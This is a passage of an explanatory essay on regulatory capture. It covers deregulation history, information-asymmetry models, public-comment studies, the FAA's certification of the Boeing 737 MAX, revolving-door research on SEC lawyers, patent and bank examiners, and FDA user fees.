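The model's weakness is that nobody can observe w. Any price between $20 and $60 fits some value of w, so a regulated price in that range is very little evidence for the model. Peltzman dealt with this by making testable predictions about how prices would change when costs or demand changed. As partial support, he cited Stigler and Friedland's estimates that regulation had no effect on electricity prices in 1912 but had lowered them by about 10% by 1937. These estimates came from the study with the coding errors, so they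 are weak evidence.

### The deregulation that few people expected

Within a few years of Peltzman's paper, American politicians were dismantling the kind of regulation that the theory described best. *Revisionism Revised?* (Levine, 1981) listed brokerage commissions, airlines, telephone equipment and road haulage among the areas where regulators or Congress had relaxed control or begun to. Two laws passed in 1980 loosened the rules for truckers and railways. The Civil Aeronautics Board's staff fell from 753 in 1980 to none by 1985, according to *Economic Regulation* (Joskow, Noll and colleagues, 1994). Staff at the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucks, fell from 1,940 to 661 between 1980 and 1990.

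The theory can explain some of this. *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks* points out that railways and air cargo companies wanted deregulation, but passenger airlines and truckers did not. Under the theory, the truckers and their union, the Teamsters, were the kind of organised group that should have won, but the gains went to the scattered public. Kroszner and Hahn (1989), in *The mismanagement of air transport*, estimated that airline deregulation alone might be saving more than $15 billion a year.

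In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman was on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee that was considering more competition in freight. He recalls in ProMarket that the truckers and Teamsters lobbied hard against it, while the shippers who stood to gain did little. Then Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called a meeting at the White House and explained that most members had truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts and were frightened of the vote. The project ended. Four years later, as president, Ford told an adviser to make transport deregulation the Council's top priority and have a bill ready within 18 months. By about 1980 Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list.

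Economists' criticism of these regulations cannot explain the timing of the reforms, because it began years earlier. In 1962 President Kennedy asked Congress to reduce the regulation of surface freight, according to Moore's *Moving Ahead*, and Joskow and colleagues note that major studies attacking airline, truck and rail regulation appeared more than fifteen years before the reforms. The research probably still mattered when reform came, since several of the researchers went on to serve in the agencies. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, as summarised in McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation*, gave much of the credit to congressional hearings that embarrassed the regulators and to reform-minded appointees such as Alfred Kahn at the Civil Aeronautics Board.

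Peltzman puts more weight on the 1970s economy. Inflation made falling freight prices politically valuable. The largest railway, the Penn Central, had gone bankrupt, and Congress was paying billions of dollars to cover its losses after nationalising it. Rising fuel prices also made it more expensive for trucks to follow roundabout routes and return empty, as the rules often required.

An economist can use these facts to rescue the model. Suppose w is 0.5 and the rules themselves have pushed the cost per unit from $20 to $35. The regulator's best price is then about $56.70, giving support of 1,408. Scrapping the rules would return both cost and price to $20 and raise support to 1,600, so a self-interested politician should deregulate. But this explanation works only after the event. A theory that can explain both why politicians regulate and why they stop has to specify beforehand when the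 change will come, and *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation* (1986) observes that the change would have been hard to predict even in 1975.

Levine suggested instead that Congress and the agencies may have been trying to serve the public all along, and that organised groups had misled them. In his account, the government corrected its mistakes once researchers and politicians publicised them. This explains the direction of the reforms better than Stigler's theory does, but it doesn't explain why the correction took so long.

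### Rules that industries fought

While price controls were disappearing, other regulation was growing fast. Starting with the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress passed a series of laws on air and water pollution, workplace safety and dangerous products, despite opposition from the affected industries. In the paper that Conversable Economist quotes, Peltzman admits that capture theory did not predict this and calls the 1971 idea of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative".

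Carpenter, in an essay collected by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, notes that established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "tooth and nail", even though the laws would benefit them by making it harder for newcomers to enter the industry. This is evidence against a reply that a defender of Stigler could make, that the opposition was for show because costly rules often protect large companies from small ones.

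Carpenter showed mathematically that a policy can favour companies that did nothing to bring it about. This undermines Stigler's 1975 advice that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". For example, a drug agency that wants only to approve good medicines might receive two equally promising applications, one from a company whose products it has watched for thirty years and one from a company it has never dealt with. Since it knows less about the newcomer, it will reasonably ask for more evidence or take longer to decide. Over time the older company will gain a clear advantage that nobody intended. This is why Carpenter and Moss's test requires proof that the industry acted to bring about the policy.

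### Bootleggers and Baptists

Firms and campaigners sometimes want the same rule for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed this after he joined the government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976. Many regulators already knew the economics he had expected to teach them. He had also expected businesses to be grateful for his efforts to remove expensive rules, but some were afraid that he would succeed.

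Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* used the laws that closed American bars on Sundays to explain how industries win favourable regulation. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal liquor while the bars were shut. Politicians could accept the bootleggers' help while giving the Baptists' moral reasons. His *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) added that the two groups care about different parts of a rule. Baptists might want to ban Sunday drinking as well as sales, while bootleggers want to ban only the sales. Baptists also help bootleggers by making sure that the authorities enforce the ban.

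His best example is an American air pollution rule of 1977. It required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if the station burned low-sulphur western coal. Power stations therefore had less reason to choose that coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the rule, and so did the eastern producers of high-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let power stations cut pollution in the cheapest way.

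Other examples are weaker. In the early 1990s the government restricted logging on more than five million acres of federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl. Timber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser, which owned plenty of forest itself, earned 81% more in one quarter than it had a year before. But Yandle reports only that the company profited and that it hired biologists to look for owls on other people's land. He doesn't show that its efforts brought about the restrictions, and the owl's need for habitat was a separate reason for them.

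Such an alliance also does not show that the rule is bad. Closing bars on Sunday might reduce drunkenness even as it makes bootleggers rich. Yandle's account suggests that investigators examine the details of the rule. When a rule demands a particular technology or exempts existing plants, it is worth asking who sells the technology and who owns the plants.

Fifty years after Stigler's article, Peltzman no longer accepts its claim that industries generally acquire regulation. He argues that they often, perhaps usually, resist it, partly because they have spent years learning to deal with the existing institutions and a new one would make that knowledge worthless. But he still accepts Stigler's claim about how regulation operates. Once an agency exists, the companies it regulates learn how it works and press their views on it for as long as it lasts, while most of the public stops paying attention.

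Peltzman thinks the cost of complying with regulation helps established firms even when a rule does some good. Proving to the FDA that a drug is safe and effective costs a large company relatively little but may cost more than a small one can afford. He also thinks the expense and paperwork imposed by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to make American banks safer after the financial crisis, drove many small banks out of business.

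## When regulators depend on firms for information

Regulators learn much of what they know about a company from the company itself. Replimune ran the trial that the FDA used to judge its drug, a power company keeps the accounts that a regulator uses to work out a fair price, and AI developers usually decide how much access government testers get to their models. The company knows more than the regulator about its costs or the dangers of its product, which economists call an information asymmetry.

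Stigler and Peltzman mostly assumed that the regulator knows what a favour to the industry will cost everybody else. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in final form in 1991) builds a theory of capture in which the regulator's power comes from knowing things that the legislature does not.

### The price of an honest report

Their model has three parties: a legislature, an agency and a firm with no competitors. The firm's technology is either good or poor, and the firm knows which. The legislature sees only the final cost. The agency investigates and, with some probability, finds proof of which technology the firm has; otherwise it finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, so it can lie only by claiming to have found nothing when it has found proof.

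Suppose a service costs $100 million a year to provide with poor technology and $90 million with good technology. A legislature that cannot tell which technology the firm has, and cannot risk losing the service, must pay $100 million. A firm with the good technology then keeps $10 million as rent, meaning income above what it needs to stay in business.

If the agency proves that the technology is good, the legislature pays $90 million and the firm loses its $10 million rent, so the firm would spend up to that amount to keep the proof hidden. Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are uncommon. The firm can instead suggest a future job, cultivate friendships with officials, avoid criticising the agency in public, or give money to politicians who have influence over the agency. These favours are worth less to the official than they cost the firm, partly because they carry legal risks and partly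 because an official would rather have money than a favour such as a dinner.

If officials value each dollar the firm spends at 60 cents, the firm's $10 million is worth $6 million to them. To get the truth, the legislature must make a report that exposes the firm worth at least $6 million more to the agency than a report that it found nothing. In general, if a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), then:

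reward for exposing the firm ≥ rent / (1 + λ)

In the example 1 + λ is 1.67. A higher λ, perhaps because of stricter ethics laws, makes honesty cheaper to buy.

Paying $6 million to save $10 million is still a bargain, but the legislature can do better by shrinking the rent. Instead of a fixed $100 million, it could pay $50 million plus half of whatever the firm spends. A firm with the poor technology still receives $100 million. A firm with the good technology spends $90 million and receives $95 million, so its rent falls to $5 million and the necessary reward to $3 million. The drawback is that the firm now keeps only 50 cents of each dollar it saves and will try less hard to cut costs. (In the full model, only a firm that claims to have the poor technology gets the weaker contract.)

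The more the legislature fears collusion, the more it should cut the firm's rent. Suppose half of all firms have the good technology and the agency finds proof 60% of the time. If nobody could influence the agency, the legislature would pay the $10 million rent only when the firm had the good technology and the agency had found nothing, which happens 20% of the time, for an expected cost of $2 million. If the firm can influence the agency, the legislature also pays the $6 million reward in the 30% of cases where the agency finds proof that the technology is good, which adds $1.8 million. Cutting the rent by a dollar then saves 38 cents on average instead of 20.

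Laffont and Tirole therefore advise legislatures to reduce what firms and other groups stand to gain from the agency's report. A firm whose income barely depends on the report has little reason to corrupt the agency. But the legislature then benefits less from the agency's knowledge, and customers pay for the firm's slackness. Where the public could do without the service, a harsher option is to offer $90 million and let any firm that cannot manage on that close down. A firm then gains nothing by pretending to have poor technology.

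In this model the legislature designs its payments to prevent all bribes. The public may still lose a good deal when an agency has a clean record, because the government has had to write weak contracts to prevent bribery. The model also gives a different account of which groups have power. The weaker contract raises prices and reduces output, so neighbours who dislike the factory's pollution also gain when the agency conceals its proof, and they may be the firm's unintended allies. Customers who want low prices gain nothing from a concealed report, so this kind of influence is useless to them however well they organise.

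The assumptions are strong. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that a legislature devoted to public welfare is an oversimplification, since interest groups influence legislators too. Officials also have fixed salaries, and few governments would pay an agency millions for an awkward report. The advice to lower the stakes is easier to follow, but it also relies on legislators who are not under the industry's influence.

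### Too much information

In that model, honest officials would solve the problem. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) argues that companies can dominate a regulator even when its staff are determined to resist. Her argument starts with how American agencies make rules. An agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and must consider them before issuing the final rule. Anyone affected may then be able to challenge the rule in court.

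Wagner defines information capture as using excessive information, and the burden of processing it, to gain control over a rule. The law does not limit how much people may submit to an agency. Appeal courts restrict the length of briefs, but an agency must consider every technical memorandum it receives and cannot charge the sender for the time. A company that expects to sue has a strong incentive to put all its arguments on the record.

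The volume of material a company submits wears down the agency's staff and drives out the company's opponents. A public interest group has to read the material to keep up, and its donors may not care about a dispute over how often a factory should inspect its valves. As the group's costs rise and the issue gets harder to explain, it drops out. The staff then hear arguments and threats of litigation from only one side, and nobody is left to tell them which of the company's points are trivial.

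All this can happen without anyone intending it. It would then fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but the rule could be just as lopsided. Wagner's remedies are mostly changes to procedure. Courts could defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups had taken part, the agency could appoint advocates for people who were not represented, and its experts could work out a policy before outside groups were able to press them or sue. Regulators could also set companies against each other, since a competitor has the knowledge to expose a bad technical argument.

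A year later, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) tested part of the argument in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, using 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules that limit toxic air pollution from American industry. The EPA had logged its contacts with outsiders, including those before it published each proposed rule. In that early period, industry averaged 84 informal contacts per rule, such as letters, calls and meetings, and another 86 contacts in response to the EPA's formal requests for information. Public interest groups averaged 0.7 contacts per rule.

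The EPA encouraged the early contact. One of its officials told Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, that the agency's staff did not fully understand what they were regulating, and that without help from the companies they would be consulting textbooks and writing "ridiculous" rules. Coglianese also interviewed a corporate official who had spent about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation and given it to the agency before the agency had really begun work on its own draft.

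After the EPA published a proposal, industry sent 81% of the comments. Public interest groups sent 4% and commented on fewer than half of the rules. Of the significant changes the agency then made, 83% weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

These figures show unequal access much more clearly than unequal influence. Wagner and colleagues did not know who had asked for each change, so they assumed that industry had requested the weakening ones. They could not separate large changes from small ones, and their coders often disagreed about how to classify the changes. An agency that expects industry to object may also begin with a stricter proposal than it wants. Rules with more industry comments received more weakening changes, but so did rules with more comments from public interest groups,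 which suggests that complicated or contentious rules attract more comments from all sides and more changes.

### Who comments, and whether it matters

Studies in the late 1990s and early 2000s found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) challenged this in *A Bias Towards Business?* They analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001, and found that only business commenters influenced the final rules. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. Susan Webb Yackee's *Sweet-talking the fourth branch*, published the same year, examined 1,444 comments on 40 rules and found that interest groups' comments often changed a rule's content.

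These results are evidence of a business advantage, but they can't show whether the companies won the argument fairly. An agency's reply to a comment doesn't prove influence either. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026).

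Tran and colleagues asked who supplies evidence when the American government consults on AI. They gathered 13,698 comments submitted to ten federal agencies in 40 consultations, some on proposed rules and others requesting information. They excluded mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, leaving 2,664. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers checked its work against 101 comments they had labelled by hand.

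In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. These figures suggest that companies were not swamping officials with research. Trade associations also cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

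Commenters of every kind tended to cite themselves, but the top 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of these 38, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their method is a weak test of Wagner's version of the idea, because Wagner is concerned with sheer volume and they compared comments of equal length. They also excluded the supplementary reports that commenters attached. A company's own test data, which may be what officials most need, does not count as a citation unless the company cites a document. The study covers only comments, whereas in the EPA's case industry's largest advantage came before there was a proposal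 to comment on. They could not measure any effect on regulation because many of the consultations have yet to produce a rule.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, certified Boeing's 737 MAX as safe in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

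The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

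The FAA authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to confirm on its behalf that parts of a new design meet the rules. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it chose these employees and they reported to its managers. Their unit had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of a little over 40 oversaw it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

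Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required that training. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, which congressional investigators obtained, record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training.

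The FAA's information about MCAS was incomplete in several ways:

- Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing it.
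- In March 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed believed that it worked only in the rare high-speed conditions.
- In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The House of Representatives' transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld the test result from the FAA.

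Aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, including the FAA, concluded in an October 2019 review that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The House committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA in its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Indonesia's investigators listed other causes of the Lion Air crash, including a miscalibrated sensor and maintenance and crew failures.

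In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements. Only one of the pilots stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

### What changed after the crashes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, activates only once for each event, and can no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots must train for it in a simulator.

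Congress changed the system of delegation a month later, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot. The FAA must approve each company employee who works on its behalf and may penalise managers who interfere with them. It may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

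The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts that held it. The FAA then capped MAX production. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found in 2025 that ineffective FAA oversight of Boeing's record-keeping had contributed to the accident. The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue the final certificates again in alternate weeks, with FAA staff issuing them in the others. Delegation is therefore due to continue, under closer supervision than before.

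### Capture, lack of staff or both

Deception explains the case of MCAS itself better than capture does. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a captured agency knows the truth and hides it from the legislature. The officials who set the training requirements did not know the truth about MCAS, because the company had hidden it from them.

Lack of staff made the deception easier. An office of about 40 could not follow the work of 1,500 people, and the FAA's acting administrator told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Poor communication was also a problem, since some FAA staff knew how far MCAS had grown but the engineers who needed that information did not receive it.

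The evidence for capture is stronger elsewhere in the FAA's dealings with Boeing. The House committee described FAA managers twice overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, in disputes over rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on Boeing's 787. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Industry had also lobbied for delegation, and the New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had helped shape an October 2018 law that gave manufacturers more control over certification.

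That lobbying comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, that industry acted with intent to change policy. But Congress passed the law more than a year after the FAA had certified the MAX, so the law cannot explain the approval. Boeing's deception and the FAA's limited capacity explain most of what went wrong with MCAS, while the overruling of the specialists is better evidence of capture.

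These problems need different remedies. A duty to disclose addresses deception, and more engineers would help the FAA check the information it receives, but neither protects a specialist whose manager sides with the company. Laffont and Tirole's advice to lower the stakes would have helped with the training decision. If the FAA had required simulator training for every new version of an airliner, Boeing would have had much less to gain by playing down MCAS, though airlines would sometimes have paid for training their pilots did not need.

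## Careers between regulator and industry

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. Laffont and Tirole included a future job among the favours a firm can offer an official, and it is a convenient one because neither side has to mention it. Researchers disagree about how the prospect of such a job affects officials while they are still regulating the industry.

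Critics predict that officials will go easy on companies that might hire them, but the economist Yeon-Koo Che showed in 1995 that the opposite could also happen. If companies hire former officials because they understand complicated rules, an ambitious official has good reason to master the rules and be seen enforcing them. The official does better to make friends in the agency and avoid trouble if companies are paying for contacts there.

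However, tough enforcement is not always good for the public. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) raise the possibility that officials favour needlessly complex rules because complexity makes their knowledge more valuable when they leave.

Officials may also favour an industry without thinking about their next job. In James Kwak's account of cultural capture, regulators more readily accept the views of people they identify with, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He expects this to matter most when a question is too complicated for the evidence to settle. Such influence is hard to measure in these cases, because an official persuaded by a good argument and one persuaded by an old colleague may make the same decision.

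A study of regulators hired from industry, summarised in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, found that they favoured their former employers, but the favouritism faded over time. This looks more like personal loyalty than lasting sympathy with the whole industry.

### Tough in general, lenient to one firm

The best evidence that ambition makes officials tougher comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. When the data ended, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC and 103 had left for private law firms.

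The study measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. It did not count victories because 93% of the cases settled. SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won more money than their colleagues in the cases that produced any, but their other results were similar.

The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on this measure was associated with 28% more money in cases that produced any. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely. Charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely, though this result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Lawyers who were based in Washington or who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency,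 but only on some measures.

More capable lawyers may simply win bigger cases and get better jobs. The researchers controlled for education and experience, but they could not measure ability directly. They found the extra toughness only among those who joined firms specialising in SEC cases. They also saw only the cases the SEC brought, and an official could do somebody a favour by dropping an investigation. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that it had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

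Patent examiners behaved differently. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners and may pay them far more. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. Supervisors must approve examiners' decisions, but they are busy and mostly approve them automatically.

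Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million of these decisions to the examiners who made them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical unit, so examiners cannot pick easy ones from a favoured firm. Examiners granted 63% of applications on average, but the rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, depending on the method. Some versions of the analysis compared an examiner's decisions on the future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on all other applications.

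An examiner might favour a firm for innocent reasons, such as a liking for its work, and then apply for a job there. Several results make that explanation less likely:

- Examiners who later left were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, by about 5 percentage points when the comparison was strictest.
- The extra leniency towards the future employer averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 in weak years.
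- Examiners who left tended to find work near their old universities, and they granted more patents to firms in those areas. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern.
- Later patents cited the favoured patents 21 to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

Citations are a rough measure of quality, but the four results are hard to explain together without the examiners' job prospects. Tabakovic and Wollmann think people's reluctance to annoy a prospective employer is enough to explain them, and none of the results implies a secret bargain.

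Patents these examiners granted to other applicants received 6 to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents did. They may have been better than average at the job, except when a likely employer was involved. The same could be true of the SEC's lawyers, because deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers' overall records, and a lawyer who was tough overall could still be lenient to a particular firm.

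### Bank examiners

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed the revolving door for weak bank supervision. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found an unusually good way to compare supervisors. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule set by law, and each gives the bank a confidential rating for safety and soundness. The researchers could therefore compare how the two rated the same bank.

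Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also failed more often in states where the state examiners were more lenient than the federal ones, although that does not prove the leniency caused the failures. Two of the four researchers worked for regional Federal Reserve banks when the state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), wrote to them about an early draft. This is a reason for some caution, because the Federal Reserve is one of the tougher supervisors in the comparison, but the researchers did not choose the examination schedule or award the ratings.

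Local unemployment explained more of the gap between state and federal bank ratings than any other factor tested. When unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50% wider, presumably because state officials did not want to damage local banks in hard times. States that spent less on training were also more lenient. Lenient states sent fewer examiners into finance, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners had been going easy on banks to get jobs.

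That result doesn't entirely rule out leniency caused by the revolving door. Agarwal and colleagues also used the share of examiners who moved into finance as a sign of the quality of a state's examiners. Better examiners may be both stricter and more employable, which could hide some leniency towards future employers. A statewide figure also can't show whether a particular examiner was lenient with a particular bank.

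Lucca and colleagues compared career moves in about 35,000 CVs from a professional networking site with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. When enforcement was intense, slightly more examiners left for the private sector, and many more people joined the regulators. If examiners earned private-sector jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left at those times. The results fit the theory that officials learn the rules and then sell what they know. But Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve", since it could not detect favours to individual banks.

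### When ambition makes an official lenient

An invented example may explain why the patent and SEC results differ. Suppose 20 companies hire former officials, and an official has to rule on a case against one of them. A tough ruling lowers her chance of a job offer from that company by 10 percentage points, but raises her chance at each of the other 19 by one point, because they see that she is good at her work. On balance she gains 9 points, so wanting a job in industry gives her a reason to be tough.

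If only three companies hire people like the official, she gains 2 points and loses 10. If the other companies never hear about the ruling, she loses 10 points however many there are. She is therefore most likely to be lenient when a decision matters a great deal to one possible employer and nobody else notices it.

In most patent decisions, the firm knows who granted or refused its application, since the examiner's name is on the cover sheet, but few other people take any interest. SEC lawsuits are public, and the court record names the lawyers. The company being sued pays the penalty, while the SEC lawyer's next employer is usually a law firm, which may get more work if the SEC is feared. This explanation is only plausible, because it rests on two agencies that differ in many other ways. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also argues,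 from separate research, that the effects depend on the agency an official leaves and the job the official takes.

The position of officials who test AI models may be closer to the case with three employers. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group, already tracks AI companies that hire former Biden administration officials.

Companies value former officials, but the reason is less clear. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) reports that a financial firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced hiring a former official. *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026), which covers the first jobs of all former civil servants in Japan, reports that senior officials from the elite economic ministries were more likely to join companies, and that the companies gained from hiring them.

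Emery and Faccio (2025) examined 12,869 US firms and found that they were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left office within the past two years. They attribute this to the regulator's knowledge, but contacts also go out of date, so the timing fits influence equally well. They also found that the government was more likely to renegotiate the simpler contracts signed after such an appointment, at extra cost to itself. I think this is a sign of influence, because expertise should matter least for simple contracts.

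### Cooling-off periods and pay

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, when former officials may not do certain kinds of work after leaving office. American rules are fairly loose. They mainly restrict former officials from trying to influence the people they used to work with, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for its clients for a year, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise them behind the scenes. A stricter rule in banking bars senior examiners for a year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised.

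Even the loose rules matter to officials. The one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies to staff whose basic pay reaches a set threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) studied the pay records of 22 million federal employees and found that unusually many people in 35 agencies earned just under the threshold. They estimate that 31% of staff in these agencies responded to the rule, giving up about $11,000 a year on average to avoid the ban. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) reports that pay there began to cluster below the threshold only in 2014. This is strong evidence that officials think about outside jobs while still in government.

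The evidence that this makes them lenient is weaker. Agencies with clustering imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations than others, but they also tended to be more independent of the White House and to deal with better-paid industries. Kalmenovitz and colleagues controlled for some of these differences and acknowledge that other differences could explain the result. Imposing less paperwork may also be good policy rather than leniency.

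They then used a model to estimate that, if the government abolished the restrictions, recruitment would rise by 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, puts the rise in leniency at almost 3%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the version of the model. The summary also estimates that tighter rules would cut the supply of recruits by only 0.14%.

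If these figures are right, cooling-off periods deter very few government recruits. But they are averages for the whole federal workforce, and most federal employees have no lucrative job waiting in a regulated industry. The effect could be much larger among the specialists a regulator most needs. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators with advanced degrees already stayed about two years less than their colleagues. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found that fewer new candidates stood for American state legislatures once states restricted what legislators could do after leaving office. This study covers politicians rather than bank examiners, but it is direct evidence that such rules can put people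 off.

A long ban on joining defence firms could also weaken enforcement at an agency like the SEC. If lawyers there work harder because those firms may be watching, the ban would remove part of their incentive.

Higher pay would make leaving less attractive without forbidding it, but it is expensive. The patent office has at least 8,400 examiners. Paying each of them $50,000 more a year would close much of the gap with private practice, but it would cost about $420 million annually. Most of that money would go to examiners who were not about to leave, since future patent practitioners made only 7% of the decisions in Tabakovic and Wollmann's data.

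Changing how the office makes decisions may be cheaper. The office could remove the law firm's name from the papers an examiner sees, or have a second examiner check a sample of grants to firms that often hire its staff. Hiding the name would not work perfectly, because examiners also discuss applications with the firms by telephone and in person.

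## Who pays the regulator and the inspector

An examiner who never wants a job in industry may still have a salary funded by the industry. American drug companies pay fees to the FDA, a public agency, at rates set under federal law. American stockbrokers pay levies to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation that polices them under the supervision of a government agency, the SEC. Companies that need a credit rating or a pollution audit usually choose and pay the inspector themselves.

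These arrangements differ in what a company can do when it dislikes a finding. A drug company that the FDA turns down cannot ask a rival agency for permission to sell in the United States, but a factory auditor knows that an owner who dislikes the report can hire somebody else next year.

### Drug companies and the FDA

User fees provide $3.6 billion of the FDA's $7.1 billion budget for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). They cover 73% of spending on human drugs and all spending on tobacco regulation. Between 2021 and 2026, fee income rose about 32%, while the money Congress provided from taxes rose about 4%.

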